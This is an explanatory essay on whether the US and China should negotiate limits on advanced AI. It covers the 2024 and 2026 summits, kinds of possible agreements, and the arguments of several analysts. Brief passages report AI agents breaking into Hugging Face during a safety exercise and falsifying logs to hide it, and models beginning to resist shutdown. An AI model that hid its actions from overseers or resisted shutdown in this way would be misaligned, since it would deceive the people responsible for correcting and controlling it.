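# A US-China treaty on advanced AI, and the argument that limits would preserve America's lead

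## What an AI treaty would limit, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. Officials of the two governments first met to discuss its dangers in May 2024, and President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed the subject at three summits in 2026. The summits produced a dialogue, a promise of an emergency channel and an assurance, so far only spoken, about the role of humans in military decisions. They did not produce a treaty, and as of early December 2026 no agreement between the two countries limits how capable an AI system either may build.

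Americans disagree about whether to seek an AI treaty with China, and they argue in terms that come largely from the Cold War. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined *arms control* as cooperation between potential enemies to limit weapons or their use. It includes more than disarmament. For example, a telephone line between two capitals counts if it makes an accidental war less likely. *Peace through strength* is the doctrine that superior power deters rivals and brings them to negotiate on acceptable terms. Ronald Reagan made the phrase famous in the 1980s, when he built up the American arsenal and then signed a missile treaty with Moscow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles the AI talks with China for Trump, reasons the same way when he credits the American lead in AI with making the talks possible.

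An AI treaty would need something to count, as a nuclear treaty counts warheads, and the candidates are frontier models and compute. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The frontier moves, so a treaty that listed models by name would be out of date within a year or so. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run models. People who propose hard limits tend to start with compute because it is physical and expensive, and few companies have enough of it to matter. In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay, the undergraduate Charlie Andrade estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations across both countries are at the true frontier. His list includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the US and Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in China.

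American *export controls* already limit China's compute by restricting the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China, as well as remote access to such chips. The United States imposes these controls without China's agreement, which makes them close to the opposite of arms control as Schelling and Halperin understood it.

The word *superintelligence* now has two meanings. Researchers use it for AI that surpasses humans in practically every intellectual task. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, including ordinary chatbots. Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake and wants all American documents to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). When American officials announce talks with China on "super intelligence", they therefore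 mean talks about AI, and the term doesn't imply that the talks concern AI that surpasses humans.

### The range of possible agreements

Regular talks are the least demanding arrangement for a government. Officials meet and describe the risks as they see them, but their governments remain free to act as they choose. Trump and Xi set up a dialogue of this kind in September 2026.

An incident channel would go a little further by committing each government to tell the other when something has gone dangerously wrong. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the US international broadcaster, that one trigger might be an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, when nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's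 models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would reserve the channel for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo pointed out that to use a channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification, and find technical staff to run it.

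A rule on use forbids a particular application of AI but does not limit what American and Chinese companies can train. For example, a treaty could require that a human, not an AI system, decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

Shared testing standards would affect AI laboratories more directly. Andrade proposes that engineers from both countries use an existing international committee on AI standards to agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, and that developers test each frontier model against those measures before release. He suggests three red lines. A model should not be able to improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on its own. He leaves institutions in the two countries to define "iteration", "help" and "autonomous", and most of the bargaining would probably be over those definitions. The two countries would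 also have to agree on what happens to a model that fails, because a shared test alone would not restrain developers.

A cap on training would impose that kind of restraint in advance by limiting the compute that any developer may put into a single model. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required American developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. A treaty could prohibit runs above a similar threshold. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability out of fewer calculations, so a fixed ceiling permits stronger models every year unless the parties lower it. Andrade raises the possibility of a weaker measure, outside audits for training runs above a compute threshold, which would make the largest projects visible without forbidding them.

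A halt is the strongest measure under discussion. A freeze would keep both countries' AI capability at present levels, while a ban on superintelligence would allow some further progress short of it. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was asking for American legislation, but a bilateral halt would have to stop Chinese laboratories too. Bessent gave the administration's position on 8 September, saying "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not.

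The phrase "pace the frontier", which became common in the same months, is less specific than a cap or a halt. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Washington to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. The letter did not specify a mechanism, as the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) acknowledges. Pacing could mean longer tests before release, a ceiling on compute or a temporary stop, so people who endorse the phrase may have different agreements in mind.

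Agreements differ in how firmly they bind as well as in how much they restrict. A treaty creates obligations under international law, and in the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A memorandum of understanding is weaker and usually records what the parties intend to do. A readout is weaker still, because it is one government's summary of a meeting and the other government may publish a different one. A minister's remark in a television interview is the weakest of these. One binding treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. The United States signed it in September 2024, but China has not joined. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not limit AI capabilities.

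### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegates came from the White House and the State Department, and the Chinese delegates came mainly from the Foreign Ministry. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. Each side published its own summary instead of a joint statement, and neither made any commitments. No second round took place before Biden left office.

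Biden and Xi made the first substantive commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting as presidents, when they affirmed that human beings should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Andrade calls this a brief, non-binding joint statement, though he cites a White House readout for it. He overstates its importance when he says it was more than the two governments had agreed on any other shared problem in fifteen years. Their joint climate announcement of 2014 contained emissions targets for both countries, and in 2015 they reached an understanding against hacking to steal commercial secrets.

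The Lima agreement restricts the use of AI in a single decision. It does not cover AI in early-warning systems or in the software that advises the human who decides. Neither country submitted it for ratification or added a way to verify compliance. Still, Biden and Xi agreed on a specific sentence about what AI must not do, and Xi's meetings with Trump in 2026 have added little that is as specific.

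### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since his own in 2017. The official American account of the trip does not support later reports by some news aggregators that he and Xi signed an AI safety pact there. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, two new boards for trade and investment, and the renewal of expired Chinese permits for more than 400 American beef plants, but it does not mention AI. An administration that publicised beef permits is very unlikely to have left out a signed agreement on a technology as contested as AI.

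After the May summit, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The announcement had no legal force and gave no time frame, and Washington had not yet announced anything similar when the think tank CSIS reviewed the outcome later that month. Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed working together on AI safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip export controls had not come up. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found little sign of progress on the core disputes.

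### The Washington summit, September 2026

Xi came to Washington in the last week of September. Expectations were low on the American side, partly because Trump had written beforehand that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He claimed that China wanted the same. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts Trump's comments with Xi's remark at the White House that AI must always stay under human control.

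This time both governments published written statements. The White House released a fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council released its own text on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from each.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
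| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency line | a channel for "SI incidents" | a channel for "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese passages are near-translations of each other, so the two delegations had evidently agreed on common wording. But while the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", the Chinese government used "AI" throughout its version of these commitments. Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, so the scope of the dialogue is the same under either name. Still, the mismatch is a reason for some caution about American accounts of what Xi accepted, because this one differed from what Beijing then published even on an easily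 checked word.

A second, less visible difference is over when the AI dialogue began. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account of the leaders' talks, Xi told Trump the two sides could *continue* their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of the technology. Beijing dated the dialogue from May at the latest, while the White House presented it as a new creation of the September summit.

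Neither the dialogue nor the channel restricts anyone's research. The two countries had only agreed to set up the channel, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. China's Foreign Ministry also reported plans for a separate memorandum of understanding on crisis communication between the two militaries, which is not specifically about AI. The day after the fact sheet came out, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open American technology up to China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

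Shortly before the summit, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that favours pacing, listed five things the two governments might achieve. It did not expect a treaty, but asked for a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns, an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on AI control, and a joint statement by the presidents. The summit produced a promise of a phone and a date for further talks, but pacing was not on the announced agenda for those talks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought even this might be close to the most the relationship would allow. According to VOA, he reasoned that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

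### The Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the coming meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been a step towards a shared testing standard.

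Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Accounts of what they agreed about AI differ.

China's official readout, available as Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), has only one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, prevent AI's security risks and always keep it under human control. The readout also reports that Trump hoped for more cooperation in "farm products, energy, super intelligence and other fields", keeping his term rather than the "AI" it uses for Xi. The only new joint undertaking in the readout is to write an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole. The readout does not mention guardrails, military decisions, model testing or the incident channel. Veja's *O pedido de Xi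 Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that details of the channel were still to come.

Trump's version was more ambitious. At the White House on 20 November he said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no further details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the APEC summit that week, Trump had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two statements are compatible if he objects to worldwide rules but accepts an arrangement between only the two powers, though he has not explained them that way.

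Only Bessent described an actual rule. In a CNBC interview on the same day, he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described it more narrowly, saying that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both versions. Requiring a human in any military decision would prevent an AI system from selecting and striking even a single vehicle by itself, whereas requiring one only at the launch of a major operation would let the system do so repeatedly once the operation had begun.

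On either reading, the rule would be wider than the one from Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but its form is much weaker. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed more than a week later that neither government had explained how it would work. The only evidence for it is one American official's account of a private conversation. Xi's sentence about human control is consistent with that account but does not confirm it, since he has several times used much the same words about AI in general. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless the two sides define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations and approve whatever it proposed.

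Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the presidents met.

The next chance to put any of this in writing is the summit of the G20, the group of major economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, as Argumenty i Fakty reported in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December he told reporters only that China would be represented in some way, according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ* (2026), so it was still uncertain whether both presidents would attend.

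## The case for refusing a treaty, or postponing it until the lead is wider

Several American specialists think the United States should not sign an AI treaty with China now, and they want Washington to do more to keep China from getting advanced chips. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg want chip controls as a permanent substitute for a treaty, while Chris McGuire, who thought the September summit achieved about as much as the relationship allows, wants them as the way to a treaty that Beijing would keep. The first steps are the same either way, so a president could put off choosing between these aims for a year or two.

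### The argument against any treaty

Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank whose analysts have long distrusted nuclear treaties, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States and China want different world orders and compete in AI for the power to shape one, so an AI treaty would leave their political conflict unresolved. They also think Trump's policy is too soft, and complain that his 2025 AI Action Plan mentions China only twice and that his administration's hope for a "decent peace" with Beijing is unfounded.

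Dodge and Hochberg then argue that AI is unsuited to limits by treaty. An inspector can count missiles, and a missile has one use. The same AI model can draft a legal brief, write phishing emails or help design a protein, and the data centre would look the same in each case. They call it a category error to apply the counting and capping used in nuclear treaties to such a technology. In their view, the real contest is over industrial inputs such as chips, chip factories, engineers and electricity.

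According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument after a conversation with one of the authors, and the authors edited it. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the section's many statistics against their original sources before repeating them.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument doesn't fully support their conclusion. Many chemicals have both military and civilian uses, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts them and sends inspectors into commercial plants. An AI treaty could likewise limit the compute used to train models without restricting how the models are used. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is stronger when applied to what happens after training, because a finished model is a file that people can copy and put to a forbidden use without any change that an inspector could see.

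Dodge and Hochberg's main concern is enforcement. An American company that broke a treaty would face courts and regulators, so they expect American laboratories to largely obey. In China the Communist Party stands above the courts, and they believe it would ensure that Chinese developers did not comply. They say Beijing favours AI arms control partly because it "intends to cheat". As precedents, they cite German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles, which the other signatories knew about and did not punish, and Soviet violations during the Cold War.

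It is hard to dispute that a secret American programme would face leaks, congressional oversight and a free press, and that a Chinese one would not. But the Communist Party can stop companies as well as shield them. Beijing halted Ant Group's giant share offering two days before it was due in 2020, and in 2021 it cut children's online gaming to about three hours a week. A Chinese government that wanted to keep an AI treaty could probably impose it on its laboratories faster than an American government could. The objection therefore depends on what Beijing would want. Dodge and Hochberg argue this point from China's record on trade agreements and from other countries' behaviour, but offer no evidence about Chinese intentions on AI in particular.

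Those who would refuse or postpone a treaty also argue that a slowdown helps whoever is behind. China trails in hardware and in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. If both countries obeyed a cap, American developers would reach it first and wait there while the Chinese caught up. If only the Americans obeyed, the Chinese would pass them. Either way, the United States would be worse off relative to China than it is today, unless the cap also slowed China's progress toward it.

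Dodge and Hochberg conclude that China will join an arrangement only if its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it. By that reasoning, China's signature would be evidence that a treaty was bad for the United States, and no treaty could be worth signing. The reasoning is valid only if every gain for one country is a loss for the other.

Their alternative does not require China's agreement. The United States would develop AI as quickly as possible while denying China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, chip-making technology, cloud access, software and talent. It would also press its allies to impose the same restrictions.

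### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a strategist who helped to found the National Institute for Public Policy and advised the Reagan administration, made the general case against arms control in *House of Cards* (1992). He argued that two states need arms control when they might go to war with each other, but the hostility that could lead to war also makes them unwilling to accept limits that matter. Once the hostility fades they can agree easily, but by then the weapons threaten nobody. Gray described agreements, in a phrase borrowed from the columnist George Will, as "either impossible or unimportant". He reviewed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear talks from 1969 onwards, and concluded that they had reflected relations between the states without changing them.

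Trachtenberg (2025), a colleague of Dodge's, applies the same thesis to today's rivals in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that China and Russia are building up their forces to displace the United States, so they have no use for the "stability" that American negotiators offer. He mainly criticizes Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty with Russia and has proposed parallel talks with Moscow and Beijing. Trachtenberg thinks such proposals treat a symptom of mistrust, and he cites Reagan's remark that the United States and the Soviet Union were armed because they mistrusted each other, not the reverse.

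Reagan is an awkward example for this view, since he signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. Gray could answer that Mikhail Gorbachev had by then transformed the relationship. But he could explain any treaty's success or failure by saying that relations had or had not already improved, so no case could count against his argument.

Schelling and Halperin assumed instead that enemies could share an interest in avoiding a war that neither had chosen. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and stayed enemies for another quarter of a century. The hotline limited no weapons, so Gray might have considered it unimportant, but a link that could prevent a mistaken launch is worth having. His paradox is most persuasive against a cap on training or a halt, which would require each country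 to give up something it wants, and much less persuasive against an incident channel.

The argument also assumes that the danger comes from the other state. The most serious reply to Dodge and Hochberg is that some of the dangers of AI come from elsewhere. A terrorist group that used a model to develop a biological weapon could kill people in both countries. An American system that escaped its developers' control would threaten Americans first, and keeping chips from China would do nothing to prevent it. The section that Claude drafted even grants that models have begun to resist being shut down, and that this makes controlling the spread of the most advanced capability "incredibly important". Yet Dodge and Hochberg recommend going as quickly as possible, which a critic can find dangerous even while accepting everything they say about Beijing.

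### Whether Washington can deny chips that it cannot count

Dodge and Hochberg's paper describes computing time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), engineers and electricity as beyond the reach of "inspections or ceilings", yet it recommends controls on chips, chip-making tools and cloud access strict enough to hold China back for years. These positions are also in tension, because Washington cannot tell whether the controls are working unless it can find out how much computing power China has.

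Someone who distrusts Beijing can reasonably accept leaks in export controls but refuse to risk them in a treaty. Export controls operate where the chips are designed and made, which is mostly in the United States and allied countries, while treaty inspectors would have to work inside China with Beijing's permission. Leaks could also do more harm under a treaty. If each policy missed a tenth of the chips it was meant to catch, export controls would still keep nine-tenths out of China and leave American companies free to build whatever they liked. Under a treaty, the missing tenth might be enough for a breakout, a secret advance beyond the agreed limit, while American companies kept to the limit.

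This defence shows that a leaky treaty is riskier than a leaky embargo, but it doesn't support the paper's broader claim that compute is impossible to inspect. The paper blames the present leaks in chip controls on lax enforcement and expects stricter enforcement to help, so it would have to explain why the same could not help a treaty. It also cites *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, for an estimate of how long the American advantage in chips will last. But that work's central claim is that compute suits governance unusually well because governments can detect it, count it and exclude people from it.

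Some tools for enforcing export controls could also help verify a treaty. Senator Tom Cotton's 2025 bill, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips to carry security mechanisms before export, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists as one possibility regular check-ins with a server to verify a chip's location. Check-ins that reveal a smuggled chip in Shenzhen could also help an inspector confirm how many chips a declared data centre holds.

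The denial strategy rests on China's weakness in chip manufacturing, but that weakness would also make China's chips easier to count under a treaty. An analysis cited by Anthropic forecast that Huawei would have 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment*. While that gap lasts, China depends heavily on American-designed chips, and the sellers have records of most of them. An embargo gives China a reason to replace those chips with its own, which the United States would find much harder to count.

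### McGuire's maximum pressure

McGuire led AI policy towards China in Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he accepts that the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists and will have to cooperate in the long run. But he does not believe Beijing would negotiate in good faith now.

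He considers an effective agreement unattainable while China believes it can still catch up and does not fear American reprisal if it cheats. China's leaders would see any limit on AI capability as a limit on their chance of catching up. He adds that any agreement would be impossible to verify. As evidence he cites the Geneva talks of 2024, where by his account American technical experts met Chinese diplomats who wanted to talk about chip controls.

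McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's calculation. Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope that it then behaved well, but he rejects this because American security would depend on Chinese goodwill. It could keep its current policy and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Chinese leaders into cooperating, which he also rejects because only a terrible disaster would frighten them enough. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", which means closing every loophole through which Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American chips or use American technology to make their own.

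He is right that the hotline and the first broad limits on nuclear testing followed within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, but he slightly oversimplifies when he says that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantive before it. In 1959 both governments signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions on that continent.

Maximum pressure is supposed to work in stages. Tighter controls slow Chinese developers, and the gap grows. Chinese leaders come to see American AI as a serious threat to their security and lose hope of matching it soon. Even a modest limit on American AI then becomes valuable to them, so they negotiate, though with little leverage. They keep the agreement because they expect superior American models to help Washington detect and punish cheating. In the meantime, American officials would keep talking with China, but only about safety,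 and would refuse to discuss export controls. After the September summit, McGuire told a panel that dialogue could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence, VOA reported.

The argument rests on three claims by McGuire: China is eight months behind the United States in AI, much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, and China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. The 2 percent figure is in the same range as the estimate that Anthropic cites, though that estimate compares two companies rather than two countries. McGuire's figure also leaves out the imported, smuggled and rented chips that Chinese developers can train on. Independent measurements of the lead vary. McGuire shows no calculation for the 18 to 24 months, so that figure is best read as an informed guess.

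There is better evidence that pressure on China's chip supply would hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. A vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called the shortage of computing resources the most severe problem in 2025, according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. David Feith, a State Department official in Trump's first term, said in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June that China has world-class engineers and enormous energy resources, but that compute is likely to be decisive (Feith 2026).

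McGuire is less consistent about verification. He dismisses an agreement today partly because nobody could verify it, but he relies on Beijing's fear of detection to make a later agreement hold. Better AI might improve American intelligence enough to detect violations. But if detection can improve, present methods might also be good enough for a smaller agreement that constrains AI development only slightly, and he doesn't consider that option.

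### The lead as a bargaining asset

Proposals to build a lead first and bargain afterwards predate McGuire's. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, and the first sweeping controls on AI chips followed within weeks. The lead was then an end in itself, but two essays in 2024 proposed following it with a bargain with China.

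In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI systems would take over AI research within a few years and produce superintelligence soon afterwards. He thought a country months behind when that began might never recover. He therefore considered a safety treaty between close rivals unstable, since each would be tempted to break out of it and would fear that the other was about to. He wanted the democracies to build a lead of a year or two, protect it from Chinese spies, and use some of that time for safety when the most dangerous work began. Once China could see that it was going to lose, he wanted Washington to offer a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and a ban on proliferation.

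Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, block or delay its adversaries' access to them, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would offer the benefits of AI to every country that supported it, until its remaining opponents found it better to accept the same terms than to keep competing. He compared the offer with Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's 1950s programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Dodge and Hochberg's paper treats that programme as a warning, because some of the technology and training ended up in weapons programmes. India, for instance, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada that used heavy water from the United States.

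Amodei has argued for chip controls ever since. In early 2025 he told the interviewer Jordan Schneider that very powerful AI would be like adding a country of 10 million Nobel-level polymaths to a nation's strength (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*). In a letter of July 2026 he argued that Chinese developers cannot surpass American models without American hardware, because models improve with compute and China can make few advanced chips. *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026) also quotes his main qualification, that Chinese companies can get partly around the controls through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs and takes far less compute.

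In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei tries to combine this policy with a slowdown. He asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He sets out three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that pacing worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

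In the essay, Amodei still asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports. He would let American companies slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*. Amodei expects that if China took the lead, it would neglect safety and could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Washington should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he again called a halt infeasible and undesirable.

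Amodei and McGuire support nearly the same chip controls, but they would use the lead in different ways. McGuire wants to keep it, because he thinks a visible and growing gap should bring Beijing to negotiate. Amodei wants to use some of it to slow down and work on safety, which would narrow the gap. If McGuire's estimate is right and American companies slowed down by the full eight months, China would catch up and the pressure to negotiate would be gone. Amodei has also said that two equally powerful AI states would be less stable than two nuclear ones, because each might believe that it could win, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China*. Anthropic proposes a longer lead in its policy paper on AI leadership in 2028. The company thinks the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop chip smuggling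 and distillation, and it expects such a lead to help its efforts to talk with Chinese experts about safety.

Beijing's first response to the September essay gave little sign that it would accept cooperation and containment together. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and a chip embargo would indeed weaken those rivals whatever it did for safety. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't refute the argument for an embargo, which people with no stake in the company also make. McGuire's theory would in any case predict a hostile response while China still thinks it can catch up.

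### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They doubt that a rival would let the United States pull decisively ahead. If Chinese leaders thought an American project was about to produce superintelligence, they would have every reason to sabotage it, and American leaders would do the same to a Chinese one.

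The three call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that suspected a rival of seeking dominance would begin by spying. It could then covertly corrupt the project through hackers or insiders. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the data centres' power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb them. Each government knows that the other can do this, so neither should gain by racing for a monopoly. This deterrent doesn't require a treaty, though the three want governments to make it safer by stating in advance what would provoke an attack and by building large data centres away from cities. They also propose controls to keep chips and model weights from terrorists, and investment in American chip-making, so they don't ask the United States to stop competing.

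The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on observation and timing. A government can see a missile launch, but it may not be able to tell an ordinary training run from one that is about to produce superintelligence, particularly if the advance comes from better software in an existing data centre. If it waits for certainty it may act too late, and if it acts on suspicion it may start a war over a harmless project. Sabotage also only delays a programme, because the victim can rebuild, perhaps underground. The threat of sabotage may still exist whether or not anybody adopts it as a strategy. That would be a problem for McGuire, who discusses American reprisals against Chinese cheating but not what China might do to an American project before any agreement.

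### How Beijing might respond to a widening gap

The main objection to maximum pressure is that fear might lead Beijing to attack rather than negotiate. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI work if they believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. McGuire's plan depends on Chinese leaders being frightened enough to bargain but not enough to attack, and he doesn't explain how Washington would ensure that.

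China can also push back in ways well short of war. It controls most of the world's supply of rare earths, which go into precision-guided missiles and drones, and American data centres depend on many Chinese components, as Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV. Partly for that reason, the Trump administration has not tried maximum pressure. By September 2026 it had kept the controls on the most advanced chips, but it was open to selling China Nvidia's somewhat weaker H200 and had avoided harsh measures against smuggling through Southeast Asia. Chan described a slower response in testimony to the House select committee on China, saying that Chinese industry is trying to build nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home and that Chinese AI companies are learning to get more out of the compute they have. Each success would reduce the leverage McGuire wants to use.

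Widening the lead would also take time. The lead is the number of months by which American models precede Chinese models of equal capability, so it can grow by at most one month per month, and only if Chinese progress stops. Going from eight months to 18 would take at least ten months, and reaching 24 would take at least 16. If the controls only halved China's pace relative to America's, it would take 20 and 32 months. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. If he is even roughly right, the first serious danger could arrive well before the lead is wide enough to bargain with. McGuire could reply that waiting does little harm when no good agreement is available today, and that his narrow safety talks could deal with emergencies in the meantime.

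McGuire has a harder time explaining why the United States would accept limits once it is far ahead. He expects Beijing by then to want "even modest constraints" on American AI and to have little leverage. Washington would be giving up part of a commanding advantage to a rival that could neither offer much in return nor easily punish an American violation. McGuire puts the current lead at eight months, and Trump has already said that the United States is not going to be putting on brakes. A president with a two-year lead would be under less pressure to change that position.

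## The case for limits presented as protecting America's lead

McGuire wants Washington to widen its lead before it bargains over limits. Other Americans who are just as determined to stay ahead of China think the lead is already big enough to negotiate from, and a few suggest that limits would help to keep it. *Advantage framing* means presenting a limit on AI as a way to secure a lasting American technological lead. It appeals in Washington because it is easier to persuade Trump to accept a restriction if it looks like part of winning. On 21 September 2026 he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", which The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) quotes.

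### Who makes the case, and what they promise

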